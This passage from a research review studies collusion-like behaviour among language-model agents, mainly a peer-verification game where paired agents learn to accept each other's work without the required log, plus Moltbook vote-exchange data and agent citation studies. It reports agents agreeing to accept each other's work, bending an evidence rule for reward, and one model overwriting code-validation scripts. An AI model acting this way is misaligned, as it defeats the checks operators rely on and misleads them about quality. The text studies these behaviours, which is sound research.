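Some pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work. To detect these agreements, Cahyono used Shi and colleagues' method, in which a language model reads the messages from the episode where both agents first accept. Cahyono found agreements in 5 of 15 Gemini pairs, 4 of 15 DeepSeek pairs and none of the 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs. One Gemini agent suggested to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". The other 36 pairs came to accept each other's work without an agreement, as would be expected from the payoffs, since an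 agent can profit from accepting without a promise from its partner.

### Changing one thing at a time

Cahyono resumed each of the 45 saved histories (15 per model) several times from the same point, changing one condition each time. This produced 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. In the memory rows, the reward had also stopped without notice.

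| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
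| Both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |

**Stopping the reward.** Most pairs kept approving work unchecked after the reward stopped. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell after the notice, but it decreased in only 8 of 15 histories. The prompt still asked the agents to maximise their reward, so Cahyono also removed that instruction. GPT-6-Luna's rate was then 59%, about the same.

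The agents were not just repeating their most recent verdicts. Cahyono cut each history before its first mutual acceptance, when the record was mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. Under the new rule, the three models' agents accepted in 29, 30 and 29 of 30 first verdicts. The test is weakest for DeepSeek, whose agents had rejected only about twice on average before the cut.

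A small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that the memory of having earned points sustains the behaviour. Ten episodes after the reward had silently stopped, pairs with their full record still accepted in 72% of episodes. When each agent could remember only its last five episodes, the rate was 24% over the first five episodes and 0% over the next five, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Recent acceptances that had earned nothing did not sustain it.

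**Replacing a partner.** Each new agent took the name of the one it replaced. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, so mutual acceptance ended. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The GPT-6-Luna and Gemini rates were lower than with the old partners (88% and 100%), perhaps because the new agent's strictness reminded the remaining agent of the rule. Telling a GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner was new made no difference.

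When the reward continued after an agent was replaced, mutual acceptance usually returned. In 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, both agents accepted in two more episodes within five episodes of the replacement, compared with 2 of 15 runs in which both agents were new. The figures for Gemini were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Every DeepSeek pair met this criterion in both conditions. When the newcomer came from a different model, mutual acceptance returned in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 for two new agents from the same two models.

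Mutual acceptance requires two lenient agents, and the experienced agent is already lenient, so only the newcomer has to learn to be. This explains most of the effect without assuming that the experienced agent made the newcomer more lenient. The newcomer's own acceptance rate rose clearly only for Gemini, from 22% when paired with another new agent to 49% when paired with an experienced one. The rates were 31% and 40% for GPT-6-Luna, and 79% in both cases for DeepSeek. Gemini newcomers also accepted more often when paired with an experienced DeepSeek agent than with a new one (68% against 44%).

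Simpler learning agents behave very differently when they change partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, studied simulated sellers that learn prices by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. They trained 1,024 pairs, froze what the sellers had learned, and matched them with new partners. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The high prices were a convention specific to each pair. In the peer-verification game, by contrast, each agent seems to carry its leniency in its record, as a belief that a summary is good enough, and this belief does not depend on its partner.

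Removing GPT-6-Luna's messages was the only partial memory deletion that completely ended mutual acceptance. Reflections may help acceptance begin, but they seem to matter much less once it has begun.

Explicit agreements were harder to remove than tacit ones. After Cahyono deleted the messages, both agents still accepted in 22 of 23 episodes when a Gemini pair had started with an explicit agreement, compared with 11 of 50 when it had not. Agents presumably repeat the terms of an agreement in the reasons they give for their verdicts, so the terms remain after the conversation is deleted.

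The condition with a 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance most resembles an exchange of favours. At $p = 0.87$, an agent could expect $8.7 - 10 = -1.3$ points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting, so accepting lowered its own expected score by 2.6 points. It still raised the partner's expected score by 7.4, because an agent earns points when its partner judges its work correctly. If both agents accepted, each could expect 7.4 points, compared with 2.6 if both rejected. In the citation model's terms, $b = 7.4$ and $c = 2.6$, so the exchange can sustain itself if the chance of another episode is at least 0.35.

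Mutual acceptance under the penalty would have been a mistake in a single meeting, but it was therefore not necessarily one here. There is little sign that the agents reasoned this way, though. An agent trading approvals should stop when its partner stops, but the remaining agents in the replacement runs often kept accepting alongside a newcomer that rejected everything. The comparison is imperfect because the reward had ended in those runs.

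When a message also named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's rate fell in all 15 histories, DeepSeek's in 6 and Gemini's in 3. The payoffs were the same with and without the message, so GPT-6-Luna apparently responded more to the explanation than to the lost points.

Agents may keep accepting after a notice only with some combinations of model and task. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories on database searches, both agents accepted in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward silently stopped, but in only 1 of 25 after a notice and 1 of 20 with the audit message.

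**Repairing the channel.** In the last condition, Cahyono told the agents that the character limit no longer applied and made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. Among agents that had been accepting work without the log, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories accepted none of it. Waiving the rule for several episodes did not make the agents ignore evidence they were given. However, the published settings list the delivery of the planted work as scripted, so the runs test whether an agent uses a log it receives, not whether its partner would send one.

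### Collusion, or a sensible reading of the rule?

Shi and colleagues use the word "collusion" for agents accepting each other's work without checking the log. It is doubtful that this meets the definitions economists use for pricing. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Harrington's definition, under which firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the profitable outcome and punish it for departing. The peer-verification game needs no such rewards or punishments, because an agent that stopped accepting would only lose points. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) instead uses the word for outcomes in which a third party loses and the agents earn more than they would at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The operator does lose a working check, but if only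 points count, the Nash equilibrium of a single episode is for both agents to accept, so they earn no more than they would at equilibrium.

The agents also had a reasonable case for what they did. Their partners were usually right, the log could not arrive, and the review kept marking them wrong for following the rule. An employee might well conclude that the manager cared about accurate verdicts and had written the rule carelessly. Rejecting everything would not have helped the operator identify good work either. Cahyono considers the behaviour a reasonable adaptation at first and sees only its persistence as a problem.

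Some small tests with GPT-6-Luna support this reading. Cahyono resumed ten histories with an auditor who asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived. If an agent said no, its partner lost 10 points. In 60 answers, no agent lied to protect its partner, although the agents had accepted in 50 of those 60 verdicts. When Cahyono closed the channel completely, so that no summary arrived either, the same agents accepted in only 4 of 60 verdicts. Accepting would still have been the better choice, since the partner was probably right. The agents seem to have believed that they needed some evidence and that a summary was enough.

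They still put some value on the log itself. Cahyono let agents bid for it, under rules that made it best to bid what it was worth to them. With $p$ at 0.87, a log that settles whether the work is correct is worth 1.3 points to an agent that would otherwise accept the work and 8.7 points to one that would otherwise reject it. Agents that had been accepting bid 7.2 points on average, well above the 1.3 that the reward alone would justify. New agents bid 10.8. Agents saved before their first mutual acceptance bid 6.8, so the drop from the new agents' bids came from playing for reward and not from mutual acceptance.

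An agent could not meet the rule's conditions for accepting, but it could always follow the rule by rejecting, so the claim that the rule was impossible to follow is only half true. The prompt also asked the agent to pursue reward only within the rule. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, sets a useful standard for conflicting instructions. The agent should point out the contradiction and ask for clarification, and it fails if it silently drops one of the constraints. The agents in the game had nobody to ask. Many did mention the missing log in their reasons, which is better than hiding it, but they then put the reward ahead of the rule.

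The charitable reading is harder to reconcile with the pairs that never received a reward, since they never reached mutual acceptance under the same rule and narrow channel. If the impossible condition alone justified a looser reading, some of these agents should have adopted it. However, Cahyono removed the verdict review along with the reward, which weakens the comparison. The rewarded agents could gain points, but they also read repeatedly that rejecting was wrong. A run that kept the review and dropped the points would show how much of the change came from the incentive and how much from taking the review as guidance.

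A sensible reinterpretation should also let a reviewer tell good work from bad, but Luo and colleagues' results show little sign of this. In the ten held-out sequences with the narrow channel, the untrained Qwen3.6-27B gave 200 verdicts, 26 of them on incorrect work. It accepted 21 of those (81%), compared with 124 of the 174 pieces of correct work (71%). The difference means little with so few incorrect pieces, but the verdicts clearly contained almost no information about quality. The agents' summaries are probably the cause. An agent that has made a mistake usually does not know it, so its summary sounds as confident as any other. This would also explain why agents that readily spot a fault in a full log can approve faulty work in the ordinary game.

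The same agents also accepted work without the complete log when the channel had room for it. In this version of Luo and colleagues' game, the untrained agents delivered the log in only half of all cases, and when it did not arrive, the reviewer accepted anyway about 95% of the time. The strict check missed some logs that had arrived with small formatting changes. A looser check counted 63% of logs as delivered, and reviewers still accepted in about 95% of the remaining cases. The reviewer could have asked for the log and waited for the next message. Agents in the original game could not send the complete log, which may excuse acceptance there but does not explain it in this version.

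Agents also break rules without a partner, so the behaviour could be ordinary rule-bending involving two agents. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave single agents office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that still lacked a signature. On average across 12 models, agents broke rules from internal documents in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the software pressed them to keep going until they finished. In 89% of a sample of the violations under pressure, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it, much as agents in the game restated the evidence rule before relaxing it.

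Rewards can have a similar effect on a single agent. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview refused to inflate medical billing codes when the task demanded a particular financial result, but it overwrote the scripts that assign and validate the codes when given a looser financial incentive. The paper attributes such cases partly to specious rationalisation, in which an agent treats a conflict between the task and a later check as a problem to solve.

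However, a general willingness to break rules does not predict behaviour in the game. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was among the six models in *Unfinished-Bench* that broke documented rules in at most 6.2% of runs without the added pressure, but it almost always accepted in Cahyono's game. Gemma 4 31B broke documented rules in 66.0% of runs, but had the lowest collusion rate of the ten models in Shi and colleagues' study. When the user stated the same rules directly, it broke them in only 1.5% of runs. This condition is closer to the game, where every episode repeats the rule. Repeated feedback that obedience is wrong seems to affect models in a way that a single task does not measure.

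On balance, the agents became lenient because they were rewarded for it or because they learned from the review that it was correct, and each then kept the habit largely on its own. A few pairs coordinated in words, but most of the records show less cooperation than the term "collusion" suggests. The approvals are worthless to the operator either way.

### Approvals, citations and upvotes

Unlike citing or upvoting, accepting work in the game earns a reward only if the work is correct. If partners were wrong more often than right, the same reward would teach agents to reject their work. The game can therefore show agents learning to endorse more than their evidence supports, but it gives them no reason to endorse work they believe is bad.

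Cahyono ran one small test of that. The test reversed Bob's saved answer in the same ten GPT-6-Luna histories, and Bob sent Alice a plea admitting that the work might be wrong and asking her to accept it in return for an earlier acceptance. Alice agreed in 2 of 27 cases. New agents and agents that had not yet begun accepting never agreed. This is probably the game's most direct evidence about reciprocal endorsement, and it suggests that appealing to past favours rarely works when the sender admits the work may be wrong. Alice would also have lost points for accepting wrong work, so the test does not show what an agent would do if accepting carried no penalty or if refusing had later consequences.

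The agents occasionally mention reciprocity in what they write. One agent that Luo and colleagues trained to follow the rule rejected its partner's task for seven episodes, then considered whether to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". It accepted in the next episode, citing mutual agreement, and rejected again in the one after.

Another difference is that citing and upvoting rarely have an explicit rule about evidence. When Cahyono's game allowed agents to accept work based on a summary, new agents accepted it in 93% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek and 99% for Gemini. Most of the work was probably correct, so these rates were not necessarily too high. But where no rule requires evidence, agents may approve nearly everything from the start, and it would then be hard to tell from a high approval rate what they had learned from rewards.

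The agents also had only one partner and judged every piece of its work, so they could not favour one agent over another. An agent choosing what to cite has to pass over some work to reward the rest, and those choices would reveal a citation ring. The game's feedback is also unusually clear, because it arrives after every episode and identifies the wrong verdict. A citing agent may wait much longer for any return and may not know which citation led to it.

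A small change to the reward would bring the game much closer to trading citations. Each agent could earn 10 points whenever its partner accepted its work, correct or not, and nothing for its own verdicts. An agent's acceptance would then benefit only its partner, so if agents began to accept more work over time, mainly from partners that had previously accepted theirs, reciprocity would be the likely reason.

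## Upvotes between agents, and how to tell vote exchange from shared taste

An upvote on a social network comes close to that changed reward. It benefits the agent that wrote the post, whether the post is good or bad, and brings the voter nothing. The voter also gives up less than an agent that cites a weak paper, so $c$ in the payoff model is close to zero, and two agents would benefit from trading votes even if they had only a slight chance of meeting again. The obvious place to look for such trades is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which opened in late January 2026 and was later bought by Meta.

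### How Moltbook works

Moltbook resembles the forum site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, and vote posts and comments up or down, while people are meant only to watch. Votes count toward each agent's karma, a running reputation score, and help decide which posts appear first. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a front page with a karma leaderboard and reports 2.8 million registered agents after three weeks, though far fewer ever wrote anything.

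Agents typically reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installs a Moltbook instruction file that tells the agent to download a checklist from the site every 30 minutes (originally every four hours) and work through it. Each time, the agent reads the feed and may comment or post.

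Karma brings no money, and there is no sign that anyone trains agents' weights on it. An agent could probably learn to pursue karma only through memory that persists between sessions. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents without such memory, but Chen and colleagues list it among OpenClaw's features. Whether an agent has it may depend on how its owner set it up.

In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, an author's karma was a better predictor of whether a post would get a response than the post's length or the author's follower count. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response 95.8% of the time.

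### What the network studies measured

A direct test for vote exchange needs a record of who voted for whom. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) note in *Let There Be Claws* that Moltbook's public interface gives only vote totals, and none of the other studies discussed here reports individual votes. Researchers have instead measured reciprocity in comments. They draw a link from A to B when A responds to something B wrote, then count how many links are matched by one from B to A.

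Four teams did this over different periods. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered roughly the first week. Price and colleagues covered 12 days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues covered 40.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | What makes a link | Links with a counterpart |
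|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | Comment or reply | 19.7% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | To 4 February | 98,569 | Comment or reply | 12.9% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | Comment directly under a post | 1.0% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | Any response to another agent | 3.3% |

Much of the spread may come from differences in method. When an author replies to a comment under its own post, Holtz counts the link as returned. Price and colleagues do not, because they had access only to comments made directly on posts. Their crawl also contains about a tenth as many posts as the 188,592 that Chen and colleagues counted up to 6 February. A crawl that misses nine links in ten also misses about nine in ten of the return links for those it records, so a true reciprocity rate of 10% could look like 1%.

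Even the highest figure is low by human standards. Holtz cites rates of 30% to 70% for some human networks, and Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for Twitter. The Twitter figure is for follows, however, and people may return a follow more readily than a comment.

Attention on Moltbook is extremely concentrated. Price and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if a single account has everything. It was 0.601 for posts written but 0.992 for upvotes received, with 97.0% of upvotes going to the top 1% of accounts. Without the top 16 accounts, the coefficient for upvotes fell to 0.837. Chen and colleagues measured inequality between posts rather than accounts and found lower coefficients of 0.627, 0.521 and 0.717 in three successive phases up to 16 February.

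The first quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each (median 21), while the last quarter received an average of 1.9 (median 1). Preferential attachment would produce this pattern, but Price and colleagues list other explanations. Early accounts had more days to collect votes and fewer competitors, and they may have had more skilled owners or help from the platform.

The vote totals are doubtful. The most popular post in Price and colleagues' data had 886,840 upvotes. That is more than half of the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook said had signed up by 2 February, yet the crawl found only 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented. The most popular post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which covered the same dates, had 7,858 upvotes. The site may have deleted the first post or corrected its count between the two data collections. Either way, it is hard to believe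 that hundreds of thousands of agents each read the post and liked it.

Findings on karma and followers also conflict. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers in an undated sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments, which they take as evidence that agents choose to follow peers with a good record. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 in a dataset of 108,490 agent profiles.

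A few extreme accounts could explain the difference. In the larger dataset, the five agents with the most karma held 551,000 points, about a sixth of the total, although they averaged only ten posts each. If such accounts have few followers, they can hide a correlation that holds for everyone else. Neither figure is evidence of exchange, because an agent with many readers will tend to gain both votes and followers whether or not it votes for others in return.

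### Karma-seeking agents, or scripts and their owners?

There are some reasons to suspect that agents seek karma. Agents on Moltbook almost never downvote. Li, Ma and colleagues counted about 305 upvotes for every downvote, while downvotes on Reddit typically make up 10% to 20% of votes. Some agents openly ask for support, including one that marked its post urgent and asked for upvotes so that its human could find a girlfriend. The researchers labelled one cluster of posts "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement". Agents also complain about the incentive. In a popular post quoted by Chen and colleagues, an agent argued that the platform rewards "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability".

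Harmful content does not seem to deter voters either. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified the ten accounts that had written the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material. Those accounts had received a total of 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

A few groups of accounts resemble voting rings. Four of those ten accounts have nearly identical totals, with about 16,000 harmful items and 13,000 upvotes each, while the average account in the analysis had 75 upvotes. Price and colleagues found 14 accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Scout, that all posted in the same few submolts. If Moltbook released its voting records, these would be the first accounts to check.

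But each group could easily have a single operator, in which case any vote trading would be the operator's idea. Zerhoudi and colleagues rule out bot farms because almost every linked X account controls exactly one agent. That is weak evidence, since somebody who wanted five agents could have opened five X accounts. The account data are consistent with this: 98.8% of the linked accounts have the default picture, and the median one has no followers.

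The evidence against learned vote exchange is stronger. Repeated exchange requires agents that come back, and most do not. In Price and colleagues' data, 46.3% of accounts posted or commented exactly once, and the median account was active for about two and a half minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors whose posts drew comments never joined the discussion below. An agent trying to cultivate partners would presumably reply to commenters.

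Agents also vote surprisingly little. Of the 6.7 million comments in the 40-day dataset, 97.3% had no upvotes, although upvoting a comment is about the easiest favour an agent could do. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the agents' checklist, which did not include upvoting until around 1 March. A new version then told agents to upvote everything they genuinely enjoyed. Over the next four days of data, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. The period is short, but the comparison suggests that an explicit instruction had little effect and that the prospect of karma would have even less.

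Li, Li and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents ignore community feedback and keep writing much as before. This is evidence against agents seeking karma by writing better or more popular posts. It is weaker evidence against vote exchange, because an agent could return votes without changing what it writes.

Many accounts do not seem to be making decisions. Among the 100 most active agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a language model to read and consider a post. In Holtz's sample, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates, including one advertising a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, accounted for 16.1% of all messages.

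Finally, people may be behind many of the actions. Price and colleagues say that public records don't show whether an agent acted on its own initiative or its owner prompted it. They cite a Reuters report that the security company Wiz had found a flaw exposing private data from Moltbook's servers, and that the site did little or nothing to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found access keys and login tokens in public posts. Anyone who obtained the key to an agent's Moltbook account could presumably post and vote in its name.

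The records give little reason to think that Moltbook's agents learned to trade votes. They do not rule it out, however, because they lack the list of individual votes needed to show it.

### Reciprocity above chance

With such a list, researchers could first test whether agents return votes more often than chance would predict. They could use the measure of excess reciprocity from the study of physics citations. If $r$ is the share of votes returned and $a$ is the share expected by chance, excess reciprocity is $(r-a)/(1-a)$. It is 0 when votes are returned as often as chance predicts, 1 when every vote is returned, and negative when fewer are returned than chance predicts.

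Suppose that 100 agents can upvote one another, which allows $100 \times 99 = 9{,}900$ directed links. The records contain 990 links, and 198 of these, or 20%, come from 99 pairs that voted for each other. If every agent were equally likely to vote for every other, each possible link would exist with probability $990/9{,}900 = 0.10$. This is also the chance that a given link has a counterpart, so $a = 0.10$ and the excess is

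$$\frac{0.20-0.10}{1-0.10} = 0.11.$$

There are about twice as many mutual pairs as the 49.5 that chance would produce, which looks like vote trading.

Now suppose that 50 of the agents care about cryptocurrency and 50 about philosophy, and that nobody votes outside their own group. Only $2 \times 50 \times 49 = 4{,}900$ links are then possible. The probability of each is $990/4{,}900 = 0.202$, and the excess becomes

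$$\frac{0.200-0.202}{1-0.202} \approx -0.003,$$

or practically zero. Chance now predicts about 100 mutual pairs, and there are 99. The agents vote for each other because they read the same kind of post.

This matters even more on a large site, where each agent meets few of the others and the uniform baseline is close to zero. In Holtz's comment network, agents had formed only 0.2% of the possible links, so the correction lowers his reciprocity figure only from 0.197 to 0.195. But agents there do not pick partners at random. Li, Ma and colleagues found 670 times as much local clustering in their network as in a random one of the same size, so almost any shared interest would look like reciprocity against a uniform baseline.

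A better baseline also accounts for how active each agent is, because two agents that upvote nearly everything will upvote each other even without an agreement to trade votes. Researchers can build this baseline by reshuffling the votes, as the physics study did with citations, so that each agent still casts and receives the same number of votes, mostly within its own topic.

Researchers must define the topic groups without using the votes. Otherwise, a vote-trading ring would become its own group, and the correction would remove the exchange they were looking for. Moltbook's submolts would not work well as topic groups either, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of those with enough posts to analyse covered nearly every topic. The text of the posts is probably a better guide to agents' interests.

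### Comparisons that separate exchange from taste

Even a good baseline can't fully rule out shared taste, because agents may share tastes that no list of topics captures. An experiment can separate the causes more directly by hiding the authors' names. Suppose an agent upvotes 60% of posts by agents that have voted for it and 40% of posts by others. With the names hidden, it upvotes 45% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, so 15 points depended on knowing who the author was. Any gap due to shared taste would have remained, since the posts are the same.

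Hiding names also removes deference to famous authors, so the comparison should match agents that have returned votes with equally well-known agents that have not. Some agents may recognise a partner's style even when names are hidden, which would lead the comparison to underestimate vote exchange.

Another comparison uses independent judgments of quality. If outside raters consider two posts equally good but agents upvote their partners' post more often, their votes for partners are inflated. The inflation could come from vote exchange or from a shared taste that leads the agents to overrate the same post. The raters should run on a different model from the voters, since they might otherwise share that taste. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but few social media posts can be checked this way.

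For the most direct comparison, an operator could randomly assign new agents to communities where votes count towards karma or to communities where they do not, using the same method in both to choose which posts to display. If agents trade votes, mutual voting should grow only where votes count. The agents should start with empty memories, because those already trading votes may continue after the reward is removed, as pairs in the peer-verification game kept accepting unchecked work.

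### How models score each other with nothing at stake

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) made versions of the first two comparisons, but with scores instead of votes and no reward for giving or receiving them. Twelve language models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored every answer from 1 to 10. In the main condition, the judges saw the answers in random order without the models' names. A second condition showed the names, and a third hid them but kept the order fixed. A model's peer score is the average score the other 11 models gave its answers across all questions.

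To check the scores against known answers, the researchers repeated the main condition with two existing tests. On 264 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, the correlation between the models' peer scores and their accuracy was 0.904. On 611 school mathematics problems from GSM8K it was 0.873, though this figure is less informative because nearly all the models did well. Models were worse at judging themselves, with a correlation of only 0.538 between self-scores and accuracy on TruthfulQA. On the 420 questions, most models rated their own answers higher than their peers did.

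Peer scores can therefore be informative when nobody gains from inflating them. But they are better at ranking models than at judging single answers. One of the researchers rated a subset of the answers by hand, and across 540 of them, the correlation between these ratings and the average peer score was only 0.520.

Showing names changed the scores even without an incentive, raising them for some models and lowering them for others. Margalit and colleagues describe the models as "prompted evaluators rather than strategic optimizers", so the effect more likely reflects reputation than vote exchange. On a site such as Moltbook, a change in votes after hiding names would show exchange only if it were larger between agents with a history of voting for each other.

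Position may matter too. The model whose answer always came first scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was random. Only that model was always placed first, so the effect might be specific to it. Similarly, a feed that keeps showing an agent the same authors first could lead it to vote for them repeatedly.

The judges also differed in severity, which can look like mutual favour. If A and B give everyone an 8 while the other judges give everyone a 6, A and B seem to favour each other by two points. Subtracting each judge's average score corrects for this. When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for severity, no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

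Models with higher peer scores tended to be harsher judges, with a correlation of −0.685. This is weak evidence that they marked rivals down to improve their own rank, because there were only 12 models and no prize. Part of the correlation also arises because the best model never scores its own answers and so judges a slightly weaker set than the others do.

The published results are averages over judges, but the raw scores could be used to test whether particular pairs of models favour each other. For each judge and each model it scored, one could take the change in the average score when names are shown, then subtract the judge's average change across all models and the model's average change across all judges. If what remains tends to be high in both directions for the same pairs, those models favour each other by name. Nobody gained from these scores, so the result would show how much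 mutual favour exists without an incentive. To measure how much an incentive adds, one could repeat the experiment with a reward for high peer scores, over several rounds in which models could see how others had scored them.

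## Citation and credit in research communities of agents

Moltbook does not publish who voted for whom, but a citation identifies both the citing and the cited author. Anyone with a copy of an archive written by agents could count how often its authors cite each other and compare that with the number expected by chance. Researchers have built several such archives, mostly to imitate human science or speed up discovery. Their results provide a good deal of evidence about which papers agents cite, but very little about whether agents return citations.

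### Why much-cited papers gain more citations

*Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (Ji, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents CiteAgent, a simulation in which language-model agents play scientific authors. Each simulation starts from a network of real papers with their abstracts, authors and citations. Ji and colleagues used three networks: CiteSeer with 2,997 papers, Cora with 2,542, and a collection of 165 papers on language-model agents. The simulated authors then added papers until the two larger networks had 5,000 each and the small one had 1,000.

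Each step of the simulation represents about five days and has three stages. In the initialization stage, the model typically invents 20 new authors, each with a nationality, an institution and an area of expertise. Authors who have published about 100 papers drop out. In the socialization stage, the first author of each new paper chooses collaborators from a list that puts past collaborators first, discusses ideas with them and writes a draft.

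The creation stage determines who gets cited. The author writes search queries, and a search engine finds the 20 papers closest in meaning to each query. It sorts them by citation count, then by topic, and shows the author a final list of 20. The author picks references from that list.

Citation counts in the networks that grew this way mostly followed a power law, as they often do in human citation networks. In a power law, the share of papers with $k$ citations is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, there are a hundred times as many papers with one citation as with ten. To find out why a few papers attracted so many citations, Ji and colleagues compared three conditions.

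| Condition | The 20 papers an author sees | Citation counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The most cited among those that match the query | Yes |
| Random search | A random 20 of 100 that match the query | Yes |
| Citation-blind | Chosen as in the base condition | No |

With random search, the power law fit worse and the most-cited papers received fewer citations, whichever model played the authors. Hiding the citation counts had a smaller effect, weakening the fit for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B but not noticeably for GPT-3.5.

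No agent was rewarded for citing or being cited, so reward can't explain the pattern. The search engine explains much of it. If 30 papers match a query equally well, the author sees only the 20 with the most citations and can't cite the other ten. Each new citation then makes a paper more likely to appear in the next search. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B also seem to have preferred papers whose high citation counts they could see. No condition removed both influences, so the experiment can't show how concentrated citations would be if authors chose papers by content alone.

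CiteAgent also shows that an innocent pattern can easily look like favouritism. Authors from the United States, Britain and China cited their compatriots at high rates, but the rates evened out when Ji and colleagues made each author equally likely to come from any country. The original rates were high because authors from those large countries had written more of the papers available to cite.

Ji and colleagues correct for this by dividing a group's share of citations by its share of papers, so that a score of 1 means no preference. If five prolific agents wrote 25% of an archive and gave each other 30% of their citations, their score would be only 1.2. But this correction could hide a ring that writes extra papers to cite itself, because those papers would increase the ring's share of the archive and bring its score closer to 1.

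Ji and colleagues did not measure whether authors cited each other back, although repeated collaboration would have given those authors many chances to do so. The models they used are also old, but a rerun with current ones should need little new programming because the code, RUC-ALGO's *CiteAgent*, reads the model's name from a settings file.

### Which papers newer models choose

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested eleven much newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They removed the search engine and nearly every sign of status. They used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Each prompt showed a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, with real titles and abstracts, invented authors, shuffled years and no citation counts.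 The model then wrote a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them.

Every paper appeared in about 30 of the 120 prompts. If the models had chosen at random, the twelve most-cited papers would have received 15.6% of citations, and almost every paper would have received at least one. Instead, the top twelve received between 23.3% and 30.2%, and each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. But in trial runs without the limit of ten references, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked random.

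The models also largely preferred the same papers. The correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.65 before correcting for noise. After correction, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same company and from 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies, so changing the company made only a modest difference.

Eight human experts completed 53 of the same prompts and showed no detectable shared preference. Their top twelve papers received 18.9% of citations, against 18.7% expected by chance on those prompts. One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the group is a limited sample of human preferences. Even so, Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any preference the experts shared was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

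Further tests with GPT-5 mini traced the preference to what the papers were about. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved each title and abstract to a record with a different invented author and year, the preference moved with the text. Paraphrasing the abstracts barely changed it. The models as a group tended to favour core methods and theory over applications. They may have learned this from human citation habits during training, or they may apply similar criteria for what makes a paper citable.

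The invented names and years still accounted for about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mostly because of the surnames. The names were random and the model had no history with these authors, so a test that hides names to detect favours will probably show a small change even where nobody is trading citations.

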